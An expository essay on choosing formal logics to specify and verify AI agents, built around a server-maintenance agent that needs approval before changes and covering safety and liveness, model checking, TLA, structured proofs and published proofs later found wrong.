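# Choosing a formal logic for specifying and verifying the behaviour of AI agents

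## What it means to specify and verify an agent

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a computer system behaves as its designers require. It starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and gives an argument that the system meets it. Computer scientists have worked on such arguments for ordinary programs since the 1960s, and hardware and software companies now routinely use some of the resulting methods. Work on verifying agents is newer, and researchers disagree about which mathematical language suits it.

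There is no settled definition of an agent either. Luck (1997), in *Foundations of multi-agent systems*, offered a working one: a self-contained program that controls its own decisions and acts on what it perceives, to pursue one or more objectives. The important feature for verification is the loop in which the program observes, chooses and acts, then observes again in surroundings that its action may have changed. A specification for a program that sorts a list only has to relate the output to the input, but an agent may never stop, so its specification has to cover what happens while it runs. Operating systems and network protocols pose the same problem, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) presents agents as the development that makes this specialist problem the normal case.

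### A maintenance agent

Take an agent that looks after a company's servers. Engineers send it requests for changes, such as installing an update. For each request the agent consults an approver, who may be a person or another program, and then either applies the change or reports a refusal. Both count as an answer. The company has five requirements:

- **R1.** The agent applies no change before approval.
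- **R2.** Every request eventually gets an answer.
- **R3.** The agent applies a change only if it knows that the change has approval.
- **R4.** The agent and the approver together can get a change through, whatever others do.
- **R5.** The approval names the same change and is at most ten minutes old when the agent applies it.

An agent can satisfy R1 but violate R3, even though the two requirements look alike. This happens if the approver has said yes but the agent acts on a guess before the message arrives.

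### Runs, safety and liveness

A state describes everything relevant at one moment: the open requests, the approvals given, and the changes in place. A run, or trace, is the sequence of states that one execution produces. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and defines a property as a set of runs. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. R1, for instance, is the set of all runs in which no change takes effect before its approval.

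A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider made this exact by asking that every violation happen at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. Write $S^\omega$ for the infinite sequences of states and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

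R1 passes this test because once the agent has applied an unapproved update, an approval one minute later does not undo the violation. R5 also passes, because a stale or mismatched approval violates it as soon as the agent applies the update.

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Here the condition is that no finite beginning is ever hopeless. With $S^*$ for the finite sequences of states, $P$ is a liveness property if

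$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

R2 is of this kind, and Alpern and Schneider list it among their examples as "guaranteed service". A request that has been open for a month may still get an answer tomorrow, so no log of a running agent can refute R2. An engineer who wants a requirement that a log can refute has to add a deadline. For example, "every request gets an answer within an hour" is a safety property.

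Judging an agent's behaviour is slightly different if its runs end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of language-model agents, whose choices come from a large language model. It defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, each with the state that precedes it, and judges plans by rules for finite traces. Under such rules, a finished plan that leaves a request open has broken R2, because there are no later steps in which to meet the request.

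Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "The agent leaves the server alone until approval arrives, and approval does arrive", the first half is a safety property and the second half is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction is still used for current systems, with little change. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others, and sorts them into liveness, safety, completeness and fairness. In its financial example, a transaction agent must not invest before a planning agent has calculated the risk, which has the same form as R1. A user who submits a request must eventually get a response, which is almost identical to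 R2.

R3 and R4 are different because neither is a set of runs. Whether the agent knows of an approval depends on which other runs would have looked the same to it up to that moment, so a single run is not enough to judge R3. R4 concerns what the agent and the approver could bring about. It may fail even though every change so far went through, if an outsider could have blocked the messages but never did. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) gives a simpler requirement about possibility, that it is always possible to restart the system. This requirement concerns the paths open to the system, and linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of single runs, cannot express it.

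### Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring

Model checking automatically tests whether a formula holds in a given model of the system. In Clarke and colleagues' version, the model is a finite graph $M$ of states and transitions, and the test is whether the formula $f$ is true at a state $s$ of that graph, written $M, s \models f$.

A model of the maintenance agent that handles one request at a time needs five states: *idle*, *waiting*, *approved*, *refused* and *applied*. The system can move from *idle* to *waiting*, and from there to *approved* or *refused*. *Approved* leads to *applied*, and both *applied* and *refused* lead back to *idle*. The system may also remain in *idle* or *waiting*. A model checker searches this graph exhaustively. R1 holds because the only way into *applied* is from *approved*. R2 fails because nothing in the model guarantees that the approver replies,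 and the checker returns a counterexample in which the system enters *waiting* and stays there forever. The designer can add a time-out that turns a long silence into a refusal, or state that R2 rests on an assumption about the approver. Clarke and colleagues regard such counterexamples as invaluable for debugging, and report that some people use model checking only to find them.

The weakness of the method is the number of states it may have to check. A system of $n$ processes with $m$ states each may have $m^n$ states, which is known as the state explosion problem. Nine requests handled concurrently, with five states each, give almost two million states. Clarke and colleagues put the limit of plain enumeration at around a million states, although compact encodings and simplified models have taken model checkers far beyond that.

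Theorem proving means deriving the property from axioms by rules of inference, by hand or by machine. For R1, the prover uses an invariance argument, showing that the requirement holds at the start and that no step the agent can take breaks it. For R2, the prover needs a quantity that shrinks as the agent waits and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of steps left before the time-out. The same short proof then covers any number of requests, but somebody has to find it. Clarke and colleagues recall that manual proofs were tedious, might be long even for a short program, and did not scale well to large programs. Uribe, in *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, considers the strengths of the two methods complementary and surveys ways of combining them.

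Both methods usually give a verdict on a model, and the program that actually runs may behave a little differently, as Leucker points out in *Teaching Runtime Verification*. A runtime monitor is a program that checks an actual run, either as it happens or afterwards from the log, and it may block an action. (*Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that the community does not agree on how runtime verification differs from runtime monitoring.) The monitor needs no model of the agent, but its verdict covers only the run it has observed.

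Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can enforce R1 by stopping the agent just before an unapproved change, but it cannot enforce R2, because a halted agent can't reply to anyone. A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce more, and could send the overdue refusal itself.

The choice of method matters even more for language-model agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* attributes the difficulty to the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, which nobody knows in advance. Model checking is still possible if one builds a model in which the language model may choose any action that its tools permit. R1 then holds only if the software around the language model makes a violation impossible, for example with a gate in front of the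 tool that installs updates. This check is useful, but it evaluates the gate and does not establish whether the agent behaves sensibly behind it.

### Expressive power and decidability

The expressive power of a logic is the range of properties one can state in it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that expressive power may matter even more than efficiency, since a verification method is useless if one cannot state the requirement in its logic.

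A small example shows how a logic can fall short. Suppose the maintenance agent must check at every second step whether anyone has withdrawn an approval, and is free to check or not at the steps between. Let $p$ stand for "the agent checks now". The requirement is that $p$ holds at moments 0, 2, 4 and so on. LTL has operators for always ($\Box$), eventually ($\Diamond$), next ($\bigcirc$) and until, and the obvious attempt is

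$$p \land \Box(p \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg p) \land \Box(\neg p \rightarrow \bigcirc p).$$

That formula is too strict, because it makes $p$ alternate and so rules out an agent that checks at every step. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) proves that no other formula in the logic expresses the requirement exactly. The proof uses runs in which $p$ is true for $i$ steps, false once, and true ever after. A formula with $n$ next-operators has the same truth value on all such runs with $i$ greater than $n$. But the requirement fails on the runs where $p$ is false at an even moment and holds on the rest, so the formula cannot express it.

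There are ways round this. One is to allow quantification over propositions, so that the formula can introduce a hidden clock $q$ that does alternate and require $p$ whenever $q$ is true:

$$\exists q\,(q \land \Box(q \rightarrow \bigcirc \neg q) \land \Box(\neg q \rightarrow \bigcirc q) \land \Box(q \rightarrow p)).$$

The price shows up in a different place, in how hard it is to answer questions about formulas. A type of question is decidable if some algorithm always returns the right answer to it. One useful question is whether a list of requirements is consistent, that is, whether any run at all meets every item. Suppose the company's rules include R2, a guarantee that at least one request will arrive, and a clause from some other policy that in effect forbids all answers:

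$$\Box(\mathit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond \mathit{answer}) \land \Diamond \mathit{request} \land \Box \neg \mathit{answer}.$$

No run meets all three. An algorithm can always determine whether some run satisfies a given LTL formula, because any satisfiable formula of length $l$ has a model with at most $k^l$ states, for a fixed number $k$, and a computer can in principle check every model up to that size. By contrast, no algorithm can decide for every program with unlimited memory whether it will ever produce an answer.

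A decidable problem may still take too long to solve in practice. Consistency in LTL is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but the time may grow exponentially. Allowing the hidden clock and others like it makes the problem nonelementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the worst-case time. Wolper instead made LTL more expressive by adding operators defined by simple grammars, one of which expresses "at every second step" directly, and showed that consistency remains PSPACE-complete.

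Singh, Rao and Georgeff say in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence) that a formalism should be expressive enough for the practical problem but still tractable, and that the balance depends on who uses it. A designer who reasons about an agent from outside can use a more expressive language than an agent that reasons in the logic while it acts, because the agent needs answers quickly.

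### The 1996 panel

Researchers have asked which formalism to choose for as long as the field of multi-agent systems has existed. Participants at a workshop at the University of Warwick in October 1996 asked it unusually bluntly. About forty people attended, many of them from industry. One panel discussed formalisms, and its members reported the discussion a year later in *Formalisms for multi-agent systems* (d'Inverno, Fisher et al., 1997).

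They complained that theories of agents were far removed from the agents people had built, and that researchers too often presented a new logic without convincingly explaining its purpose. They cited Yoav Shoham's proposal for agent-oriented programming, which contained a logic for reasoning about agents and a language for programming them. The logic and the language used the same symbols but had no precise link between them. For R3, a formula with an operator for knowledge helps the company only if someone specifies which contents of the agent's memory count as knowing that a change has approval.

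One of the questions before the panel began from the claim that at least 90% of the "next 700 formalisms" for reasoning about agents would have no impact on the field. This was a provocation, not a finding, but the panellists took the point and compared what existing approaches had to offer. Three were on the table:

- Established specification languages from software engineering, such as Z and CSP, give specifications in the strict engineering sense but are weaker on time and on mental attitudes such as belief.
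- Executable temporal logics let the specification run as a program. They express less, but they spare the developer the slow and error-prone work of refining a specification into code.
- Modal logics, which add operators such as "the agent believes that", express the relations between knowledge, belief and desire well, though panellists doubted whether anyone could turn the results into working programs.

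The panel did not agree on an approach. Some members wanted new techniques for agents, others preferred to combine existing logics, and Maarten de Rijke denied that agents needed special formalisms. However, d'Inverno and colleagues recorded a consensus that researchers should avoid unnecessarily sophisticated formalisms.

Their list did not include proof assistants, programs that check a proof step by step. These have since become serious candidates, and there are now four competing views. Advocates of ordinary mathematics hold that a careful prose proof can state all five requirements as they stand and that a special logic mostly adds translation work. Advocates of dedicated logics answer that a few well-chosen operators for time, knowledge or ability make automatic checking possible, which prose does not. Those who favour higher-order logic in a proof assistant want the range of ordinary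 mathematics with every proof step checked by machine. Those who would combine formalisms doubt that any single language suits R1, R3 and R5 equally well, and would use whichever language best fits each requirement.

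## The case for ordinary mathematics and informal proof

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport is probably the best-known defender of ordinary mathematics as a specification language. He has worked since the 1970s on concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time and affect one another. His ordinary mathematics consists of numbers, sets, functions and sequences, with the usual connectives and quantifiers. In *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (1993) estimated that it makes up 95% of a specification and 95% of a proof. He uses operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually", only for the rest.

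The figure comes from one specification, about 700 lines long, for a switch in a local area network. One switch is weak evidence about agents, but Lamport also has a general reason to expect similar proportions elsewhere. Every system handles data, so any method of reasoning about systems has to include the mathematics of data. He adds that there is usually only one way to prove a given algorithm correct, and that the proof is much the same in every formalism. On this view, anyone who adopts a new logic must learn new rules and tools and still find the same argument.

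### A hand proof of R1

R1 is the property that the maintenance agent applies no change before approval. To prove it by hand, let $C$ be the possibly infinite set of all changes that engineers might ever request. A state consists of five subsets of $C$: the changes requested ($\mathit{req}$), the changes approved ($\mathit{ok}$), the changes whose approval has reached the agent's inbox ($\mathit{inb}$), the changes applied ($\mathit{done}$) and the changes refused ($\mathit{ref}$). All five start empty.

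The system can take five kinds of step. A prime marks a set's value after the step, and any set that does not appear with a prime on a line is unchanged by that step.

- $\mathit{Request}(c)$: if $c \notin \mathit{req}$, then $\mathit{req}' = \mathit{req} \cup \{c\}$.
- $\mathit{Approve}(c)$: if $c \in \mathit{req} \setminus \mathit{ok}$, then $\mathit{ok}' = \mathit{ok} \cup \{c\}$.
- $\mathit{Deliver}(c)$: if $c \in \mathit{ok} \setminus \mathit{inb}$, then $\mathit{inb}' = \mathit{inb} \cup \{c\}$.
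- $\mathit{Apply}(c)$: if $c \in \mathit{inb} \setminus (\mathit{done} \cup \mathit{ref})$, then $\mathit{done}' = \mathit{done} \cup \{c\}$.
- $\mathit{Refuse}(c)$: if $c \in \mathit{req} \setminus (\mathit{done} \cup \mathit{ref})$, then $\mathit{ref}' = \mathit{ref} \cup \{c\}$.

Each "if" gives a condition that must hold for the step to happen. The agent may refuse without hearing from the approver, because it may have waited too long.

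R1 becomes the claim that $\mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$ in every state. This captures the order of events because nothing ever leaves $\mathit{ok}$ and no single step both approves and applies a change. Every change in $\mathit{done}$ must therefore have been approved before the step that applied it.

The obvious proof is to show that $\mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$ holds at the start and that no step can break it. It fails at $\mathit{Apply}(c)$. The agent looks in its inbox, and nothing in $\mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$ rules out an inbox that contains an approval nobody gave. Such a state never arises, but the proof has to establish that. So we need a stronger invariant:

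$$\mathit{Inv}:\quad \mathit{inb} \subseteq \mathit{ok}\ \land\ \mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}.$$

$\mathit{Inv}$ holds at the start, when all the sets are empty. $\mathit{Deliver}(c)$ adds $c$ to $\mathit{inb}$ only if $c$ is in $\mathit{ok}$. $\mathit{Apply}(c)$ adds $c$ to $\mathit{done}$ only if $c$ is in $\mathit{inb}$ and therefore, by $\mathit{Inv}$, in $\mathit{ok}$. No other step adds anything to $\mathit{inb}$ or $\mathit{done}$. By induction, $\mathit{Inv}$ holds in every state of every run, and R1 follows.

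The only creative step in this proof was noticing that the invariant had to mention the inbox. According to Lamport, the hard part of most such proofs is finding the invariant and checking that each step preserves it.

### The same specification in TLA

Lamport's notation for specifications of this kind is the temporal logic of actions (TLA). An action is a formula, like the five above, that relates the state before a step to the state after it. In *The Temporal Logic of Actions*, Lamport writes both the system and the requirement as TLA formulas, so "the system meets the requirement" means that the first formula implies the second.

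Let $\mathit{Init}$ state that all five sets are empty, let $\mathit{Next}$ state that one of the five kinds of step happens for some $c$ in $C$, and let $v$ be the list of the five sets. The specification is

$$\mathit{Spec}:\quad \mathit{Init} \land \Box[\mathit{Next}]_v \land \forall c \in C:\ \mathrm{WF}_v(\mathit{Apply}(c) \lor \mathit{Refuse}(c)).$$

The box means "always". The brackets in $[\mathit{Next}]_v$ allow any step that either satisfies $\mathit{Next}$ or leaves everything in $v$ unchanged. The agent can therefore read forty log files between receiving an approval and applying the change without violating the specification. Lamport gives the example of a clock that displays seconds, which should satisfy the specification of a clock that displays only hours and minutes. This tolerance also means that no TLA formula can state a requirement that counts steps, such as the earlier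 one about checking at every second step.

WF stands for weak fairness, which means that if, from some moment on, the agent can always apply or refuse $c$, then it eventually does one or the other. This implies R2, the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. An unanswered request stays in $\mathit{req}$, so the agent can refuse it at every later moment, and by weak fairness it must eventually refuse or apply it.

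R1 becomes $\mathit{Spec} \Rightarrow \Box(\mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok})$. To prove it one needs three facts:

$$\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}, \qquad \mathit{Inv} \land [\mathit{Next}]_v \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}', \qquad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow \mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}.$$

None of the three facts contains a temporal operator. They are elementary set theory, with the primed and unprimed sets as different variables. The proof of R1 uses one temporal rule, which turns "true at the start and preserved by every step" into "always true", and does not use the fairness condition.

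With so little temporal logic left, one might drop it and write time as an ordinary variable. R2 would then be

$$\forall c \in C\ \forall t:\ c \in \mathit{req}(t) \Rightarrow \exists s \geq t:\ c \in \mathit{done}(s) \cup \mathit{ref}(s).$$

Lamport (2010) rejects this in *Temporal Logic*. Nissim Francez had used explicit time throughout his 1976 thesis, and Lamport found the result messy even for formulas as simple as this one. He also recalls that his own early liveness proofs read well in prose but became ugly when he formalised them, until he and Susan Owicki adopted temporal logic.

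He nevertheless calls temporal logic an evil, because an ordinary method of proof fails in it. Mathematicians prove "if $P$ then $Q$" by assuming $P$ and deriving $Q$. In temporal logic, assuming $P$ means assuming it at every moment, so $\Box P$ follows. But $P \Rightarrow \Box P$ is false in general, since an agent that is idle at the start need not stay idle. Lamport writes that temporal logic once led him and his colleague Martín Abadi to believe a false result for several days. He would therefore use it only for liveness, where he knows of nothing better.

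### The trouble with lists of properties

Lamport came to this position after an early enthusiasm for temporal logic. Around 1980, he and his colleagues hoped to specify whole systems as lists of temporal formulas, one for each property. He was going to co-author a paper on the method with Richard Schwartz and Michael Melliar-Smith, but he had his name taken off it after watching them spend days trying to specify a first-in-first-out queue, which he considered a trivial example.

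A queue is much easier to specify with a sequence $q$, initially empty, than by its properties. Putting $x$ in sets $q' = q \circ \langle x \rangle$, which appends $x$. Taking something out of a non-empty queue delivers the first element and sets $q'$ to the rest. A description by properties has to match each departure with its own arrival, and a few operators for time offer no direct way to do that. The property "whatever comes out went in earlier" allows a faulty queue that accepts one message and delivers it twice. Adding "nothing comes out twice" would be too strict, because a user may send the same message twice.

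Other researchers thought the problem was too few operators, so they invented richer temporal logics. Lamport tried that too, then concluded that the problem was writing a specification as a list of properties, because people cannot work out what the properties imply together. He cites two such lists, both written by engineers to specify how processors share memory. The published specification for the Alpha processor allowed a program to write an arbitrary value that was justified only by a later read of that value. In an early version of the specification for Intel's Itanium, he and his colleagues found errors in very simple examples.

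The company's requirements R1 to R5 are such a list, with the weakness he describes. An agent that refuses every request satisfies R1, R2, R3 and R5. Lamport's remedy is to specify an abstract program, like the five kinds of step above, and derive properties from it as theorems. Critics replied that such a program contains variables like $\mathit{inb}$ that an implementer may copy needlessly. In TLA, an existential quantifier can hide these variables, so the system need only behave as if they existed.

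This argument is persuasive for a queue, whose designer knows everything it should do, but weaker for an agent. The company may know five things it wants from the agent without knowing what the agent's complete behaviour should be, in which case it can only specify a list of properties.

### Z and the argument against special formalisms

Lamport wrote about concurrent systems in general, and Maarten de Rijke made the corresponding point about agents on the 1996 panel. According to d'Inverno and colleagues, he granted that a formalism for agents should be modular, should scale, and should let one specify how components interact, but he saw no reason for special tools because designers of other software need the same things. This argument is narrower than Lamport's because it does not support prose proofs. De Rijke also thought it better to combine existing logics than to build a new one, though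 he doubted that anyone could yet do this well for concepts that interact, such as knowledge and belief.

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno specified agents in Z, an established notation based on set theory. Its basic unit, the schema, groups variables with the conditions on them, and one schema can include another. A designer could write a general schema for agents, include it in a schema for agents that need approval, and add the sets $\mathit{ok}$ and $\mathit{inb}$ only to the second. Luck and d'Inverno claimed three benefits: readable and unambiguous definitions, a single account of a system and its operations in which one can compare designs, and refinement by stages. They used their framework to analyse social relationships between agents and to evaluate existing systems.

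All three benefits concern description. Knowing exactly what two designs have in common is useful, but it doesn't show that either satisfies R1. Critics also objected that Z is poorly suited to interaction between agents. Advocates of this general notation proposed using it to describe how each agent's state changes when a message arrives. For questions about the protocol, such as whether it can deadlock, they would switch to a second notation, CSP, which is designed for communicating processes.

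### What the approach demands of a logic

The real strength of ordinary mathematics shows in the other requirements. R5 says that the approval names the same change and is at most ten minutes old. Lamport handles real time by adding a variable $\mathit{now}$ that only increases, and he uses it to require that a counter go up at least once every $\sqrt{2}$ seconds. For R5, let the inbox hold pairs $(c, t)$ of a change and the time of its approval in minutes, and add a condition to $\mathit{Apply}(c)$:

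$$\exists t:\ (c, t) \in \mathit{inb} \land \mathit{now} - t \leq 10.$$

R3, the requirement that the agent knows of the approval, goes beyond TLA, which like LTL describes single runs. It does not go beyond ordinary mathematics. Let $R$ be the set of all runs of the system and $\mathit{view}(\sigma, n)$ everything the agent has received and done in run $\sigma$ up to moment $n$. The agent knows at that moment that $c$ has approval if

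$$\forall \rho \in R\ \forall m:\ \mathit{view}(\rho, m) = \mathit{view}(\sigma, n) \Rightarrow c \in \mathit{ok}(\rho, m).$$

In words, $c$ has approval in every situation that looks the same to the agent. The hand proof of R1 already contains the proof of R3. The agent applies $c$ only if $c$ is in its inbox, and the inbox is part of its view. So $c$ is also in the inbox in any situation that looks the same, and by $\mathit{Inv}$, $c$ has approval there.

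R4 quantifies over strategies, which are functions from what an agent has seen to what it does next. R4 holds if there is a strategy for the agent and one for the approver such that a requested change goes through in every run that follows both. R4 fails in the model above. $\mathit{Spec}$ does not guarantee that $\mathit{Deliver}(c)$ ever happens, so an outsider can delay the approval forever.

A logic for this style of work must therefore allow free quantification over data, sets, functions and runs. Even so, Lamport needs only four operators for everyday mathematics: "and", "not", set membership, and one that picks an arbitrary object with a given property. But truth in a language this rich is not decidable, so somebody has to find and check each proof.

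### Published proofs that turned out to be wrong

Readers do miss errors in careful prose proofs, and one well-documented case involves a proof by Lamport himself. He and Melliar-Smith had published an algorithm for keeping the clocks of several computers in step. Aircraft designers need this kind of algorithm when redundant flight-control computers vote on each command. Keeping the clocks in step is hard because a broken clock may look slow to one computer and fast to another, and so drive two good clocks apart.

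In the algorithm, each computer measures how far the other clocks are from its own, counts any difference larger than a limit $\Delta$ as zero, and adjusts its clock by the average. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ clocks are faulty, that working clocks start a round at most $\delta$ apart, and that each reading is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. Two working computers can then disagree by $2\varepsilon$ about a working clock and by $\delta + 2\Delta$ about a faulty one. Their averages differ by at most

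$$\frac{(n-m)\,2\varepsilon + m(\delta + 2\Delta)}{n},$$

which is no more than $\delta$ provided that $\delta \geq 2\varepsilon + 2m\Delta/(n-m)$. So far the argument is easy. The full theorem has to allow for clocks that drift between rounds and for computers that do not adjust at the same instant, and the condition on $\delta$ acquires four more terms.

Rushby and von Henke (1993), in *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems*, report that they read Lamport and Melliar-Smith's published proof for several days without convincing themselves of all the details. They then rebuilt it in a mechanical proof checker and found that four of the five lemmas were false or otherwise flawed. The main induction was also wrong, because it was meant to show that the clocks stay strictly less than $\delta$ apart, but its last step yielded only "approximately less". Lamport and Melliar-Smith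 had used approximate equalities to simplify the calculations. Rushby and von Henke found that exact ones removed a whole class of errors and also made the argument simpler.

The algorithm was still correct, but under slightly different assumptions and limits on its parameters. The differences matter in practice because hardware engineers build to those assumptions. In their first report on the work, *Formal Verification of the Interactive Convergence Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, Rushby and von Henke (1989) called the original presentation unusually precise and detailed. Their initial check took a little over one person-month, and it also missed an error. A perfect clock could not satisfy their first definition of a good clock, and another researcher, Bill Young, had to point this out.

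Chord is a more serious case because the design itself was faulty. The protocol spreads stored data across many computers, which arrange themselves in a ring. Each member keeps a pointer to its successor and a spare pointer to the next member along, in case the successor fails. The original 2001 paper claimed "provable correctness" and won an award ten years later for its lasting influence. Correctness here means that the members eventually repair the ring once computers stop joining and failing.

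Pamela Zave of AT&T built a small model of the Chord protocol and had a program search it exhaustively. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* reports that no published version was correct under the original assumptions about failures. In the 2001 version, each property that the designers had claimed as an invariant could fail. One of her counterexamples starts from a ring of two members, each with the other as its successor and itself as its spare successor. Two new computers join, one in each gap, and both fail before the old members have updated their spares. Each old member then falls back on itself, and the network splits into two rings that never rejoin.

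Zave criticises the original proofs for undefined terms and unstated assumptions. Zave (2010), in *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy*, had already noted that the only proof covered computers joining and ignored failures. The protocol is correct when computers only join. Zave (2015) gave a corrected version with a mostly automated proof, whose invariant includes a minimum ring size. David Wetherall, in his public review of her earlier paper, thought it unclear whether the faults mattered in practice, since real systems may have other ways to repair a broken ring.

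The third case comes from Amazon Web Services, which launched its database DynamoDB in January 2012. According to the *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* on Lamport's website, the engineer who designed its protection against failures had tested it extensively and written detailed informal proofs. He then learned TLA+, the specification language based on TLA, and described the design in it within a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of failures that could cause the database to lose data.

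The engineer, Tim Rath, later discussed the bugs he had found this way in a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a blog post by his colleague Hamilton. He wrote that they were easy to fix, but he doubted that any amount of thinking would have revealed them. One reason, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), is that people are bad at judging how rare a combination of events is in a system that handles millions of requests per second. Amazon's engineers still use TLA+, which *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes alongside a second modelling language and several kinds of testing.

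These cases became known because the proofs failed, so we can't infer from them how often hand proofs fail. They also count only against informal proof, not against writing specifications in ordinary mathematics, because in all three cases it was human checking that failed. Rath found the fault after writing the design in Lamport's own mathematical notation. Rushby and von Henke wanted specifications as close as possible to conventional mathematics, so that human reviewers could read them.

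The three systems are distributed systems, in which separate computers exchange messages and some of them may fail. None is an AI agent, but the maintenance agent, the approver and the servers also form a distributed system, so the same faults can occur there. R5 also depends on clock synchronisation. If the approver's clock and the agent's clock may differ by $\delta$ minutes, the agent must reject any approval that looks more than $10 - \delta$ minutes old. The comparison does not extend to the agent's choices, because Chord's members follow fixed rules that anyone can read and a language model does not. A hand proof of R1, like a model checker, can therefore cover only the software around the model.

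### Lamport's reply: structured proofs

Lamport accepts that prose proofs are unreliable, and he blames the prose. Proofs about algorithms are rarely deep but contain many details, and when he wrote them in ordinary paragraphs, he could never be sure he had included every detail. In *How to write a 21st century proof*, Lamport (2012) recommends a hierarchy of numbered steps, each with its own proof that names every earlier fact it uses. If the proof of a step is not obvious, the writer breaks it into smaller steps one level down. The last step at each level is the goal itself, so the writer cannot finish without proving it. He advises writers to imagine a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion.

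Suppose the company now lets the approver withdraw an approval. This adds a sixth kind of step, $\mathit{Withdraw}(c)$, with $\mathit{ok}' = \mathit{ok} \setminus \{c\}$. The prose proof of R1 ended with the remark that no other step adds anything to $\mathit{inb}$ or $\mathit{done}$. That is still true, and a hurried reader might let the proof pass. But it also relied on the fact that nothing ever leaves $\mathit{ok}$, which stood two paragraphs earlier and served a different purpose there. In Lamport's format the second of the three facts, that every step preserves $\mathit{Inv}$, looks like this:

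- 2.1. $\mathit{Request}(c)$, $\mathit{Refuse}(c)$ and idle steps preserve $\mathit{Inv}$. *Proof:* by definition they leave $\mathit{inb}$, $\mathit{ok}$ and $\mathit{done}$ unchanged.
- 2.2. $\mathit{Approve}(c)$ preserves $\mathit{Inv}$. *Proof:* $\mathit{ok} \subseteq \mathit{ok}'$, and the other two sets are unchanged.
- 2.3. $\mathit{Deliver}(c)$ preserves $\mathit{Inv}$. *Proof:* $c \in \mathit{ok}$, by the condition on $\mathit{Deliver}$.
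- 2.4. $\mathit{Apply}(c)$ preserves $\mathit{Inv}$. *Proof:* $c \in \mathit{inb}$, by the condition on $\mathit{Apply}$, and $\mathit{inb} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$, by $\mathit{Inv}$.
- 2.5. $\mathit{Withdraw}(c)$ preserves $\mathit{Inv}$. *Proof:* ?
- 2.6. Q.E.D. *Proof:* by 2.1 to 2.5, since there are no other steps.

Step 2.5 has no proof, because it is false. If the approval is already in the inbox, the agent can still act on it after the withdrawal. The designer could let a withdrawal take effect only for changes not yet applied, and only at the moment the approval also leaves the agent's inbox. Then 2.5 is true. However, a message already on its way can arrive after the withdrawal, and the definition of $\mathit{Deliver}$ rules this out, so that definition is now suspect too. No step of the proof reveals this problem, because the mistake is in the model.

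Lamport writes that structured proofs make it "possible, not inevitable" to eliminate errors. He tells of a mathematician who tried to find a known mistake in a textbook proof by writing the proof in this form, and missed it until he typed up his version for Lamport to read. Lamport's evidence is his own experience since about 1991 and a few letters and reviews, and it is mixed on readability. One referee found a long structured proof very tedious, while another, who read such a proof in full, thought the format might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable.

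He was also cautious about machine checking. In 2012 he expected it to take decades for machine-checked proofs to become as easy to write as careful informal ones, and he saw little reason for mathematicians to bother with them until then. He was already less reluctant about machine checking for algorithms. The appendix to the same paper contains a machine-checked proof, written in TLA+ with the tools he and his colleagues had built for verifying concurrent systems.

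## The case for dedicated logics with few operators

A structured proof still needs one person to find the invariant and another to read the result. Advocates of dedicated logics would give both jobs to a program. To do so, they accept a less expressive language, in which a formula may use a few operators, for example for time and knowledge, but cannot quantify over arbitrary sets, functions or runs. A model checker can then decide without human help whether the formula holds in a finite model.

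*Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto* (Halpern and Vardi, 1991) made this case for reasoning about knowledge. The standard approach in AI was to store what an agent knows as a collection of formulas and to say that the agent knows a fact if the fact is provable from them. As *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin, 1994) explains, Halpern and Vardi wanted to describe the agent's knowledge with a semantic model instead. One then checks whether the fact is true in that model.

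Checking whether a statement follows from other statements is much harder than checking whether it is true of one given system. Suppose a server has twenty on-off settings. A statement about them follows from a list of others if it is true in every configuration that makes the whole list true, and there are about a million configurations to check. Checking the statement against one given configuration takes a single evaluation. Designers usually have one particular system in mind, so they often need only the easier check.

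Researchers tried theorem proving for logics of knowledge, but according to Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, it never attracted much attention for concrete systems, partly because some of the logics are so complex. The first work they know of on model checking for knowledge and time dates from 1999, eight years after the manifesto. By then model checking was well established for time alone. In his introduction to the Turing lecture of Clarke and colleagues, Vardi wrote that model checking often gives engineers in the electronics industry considerable assurance that their initial designs are correct.

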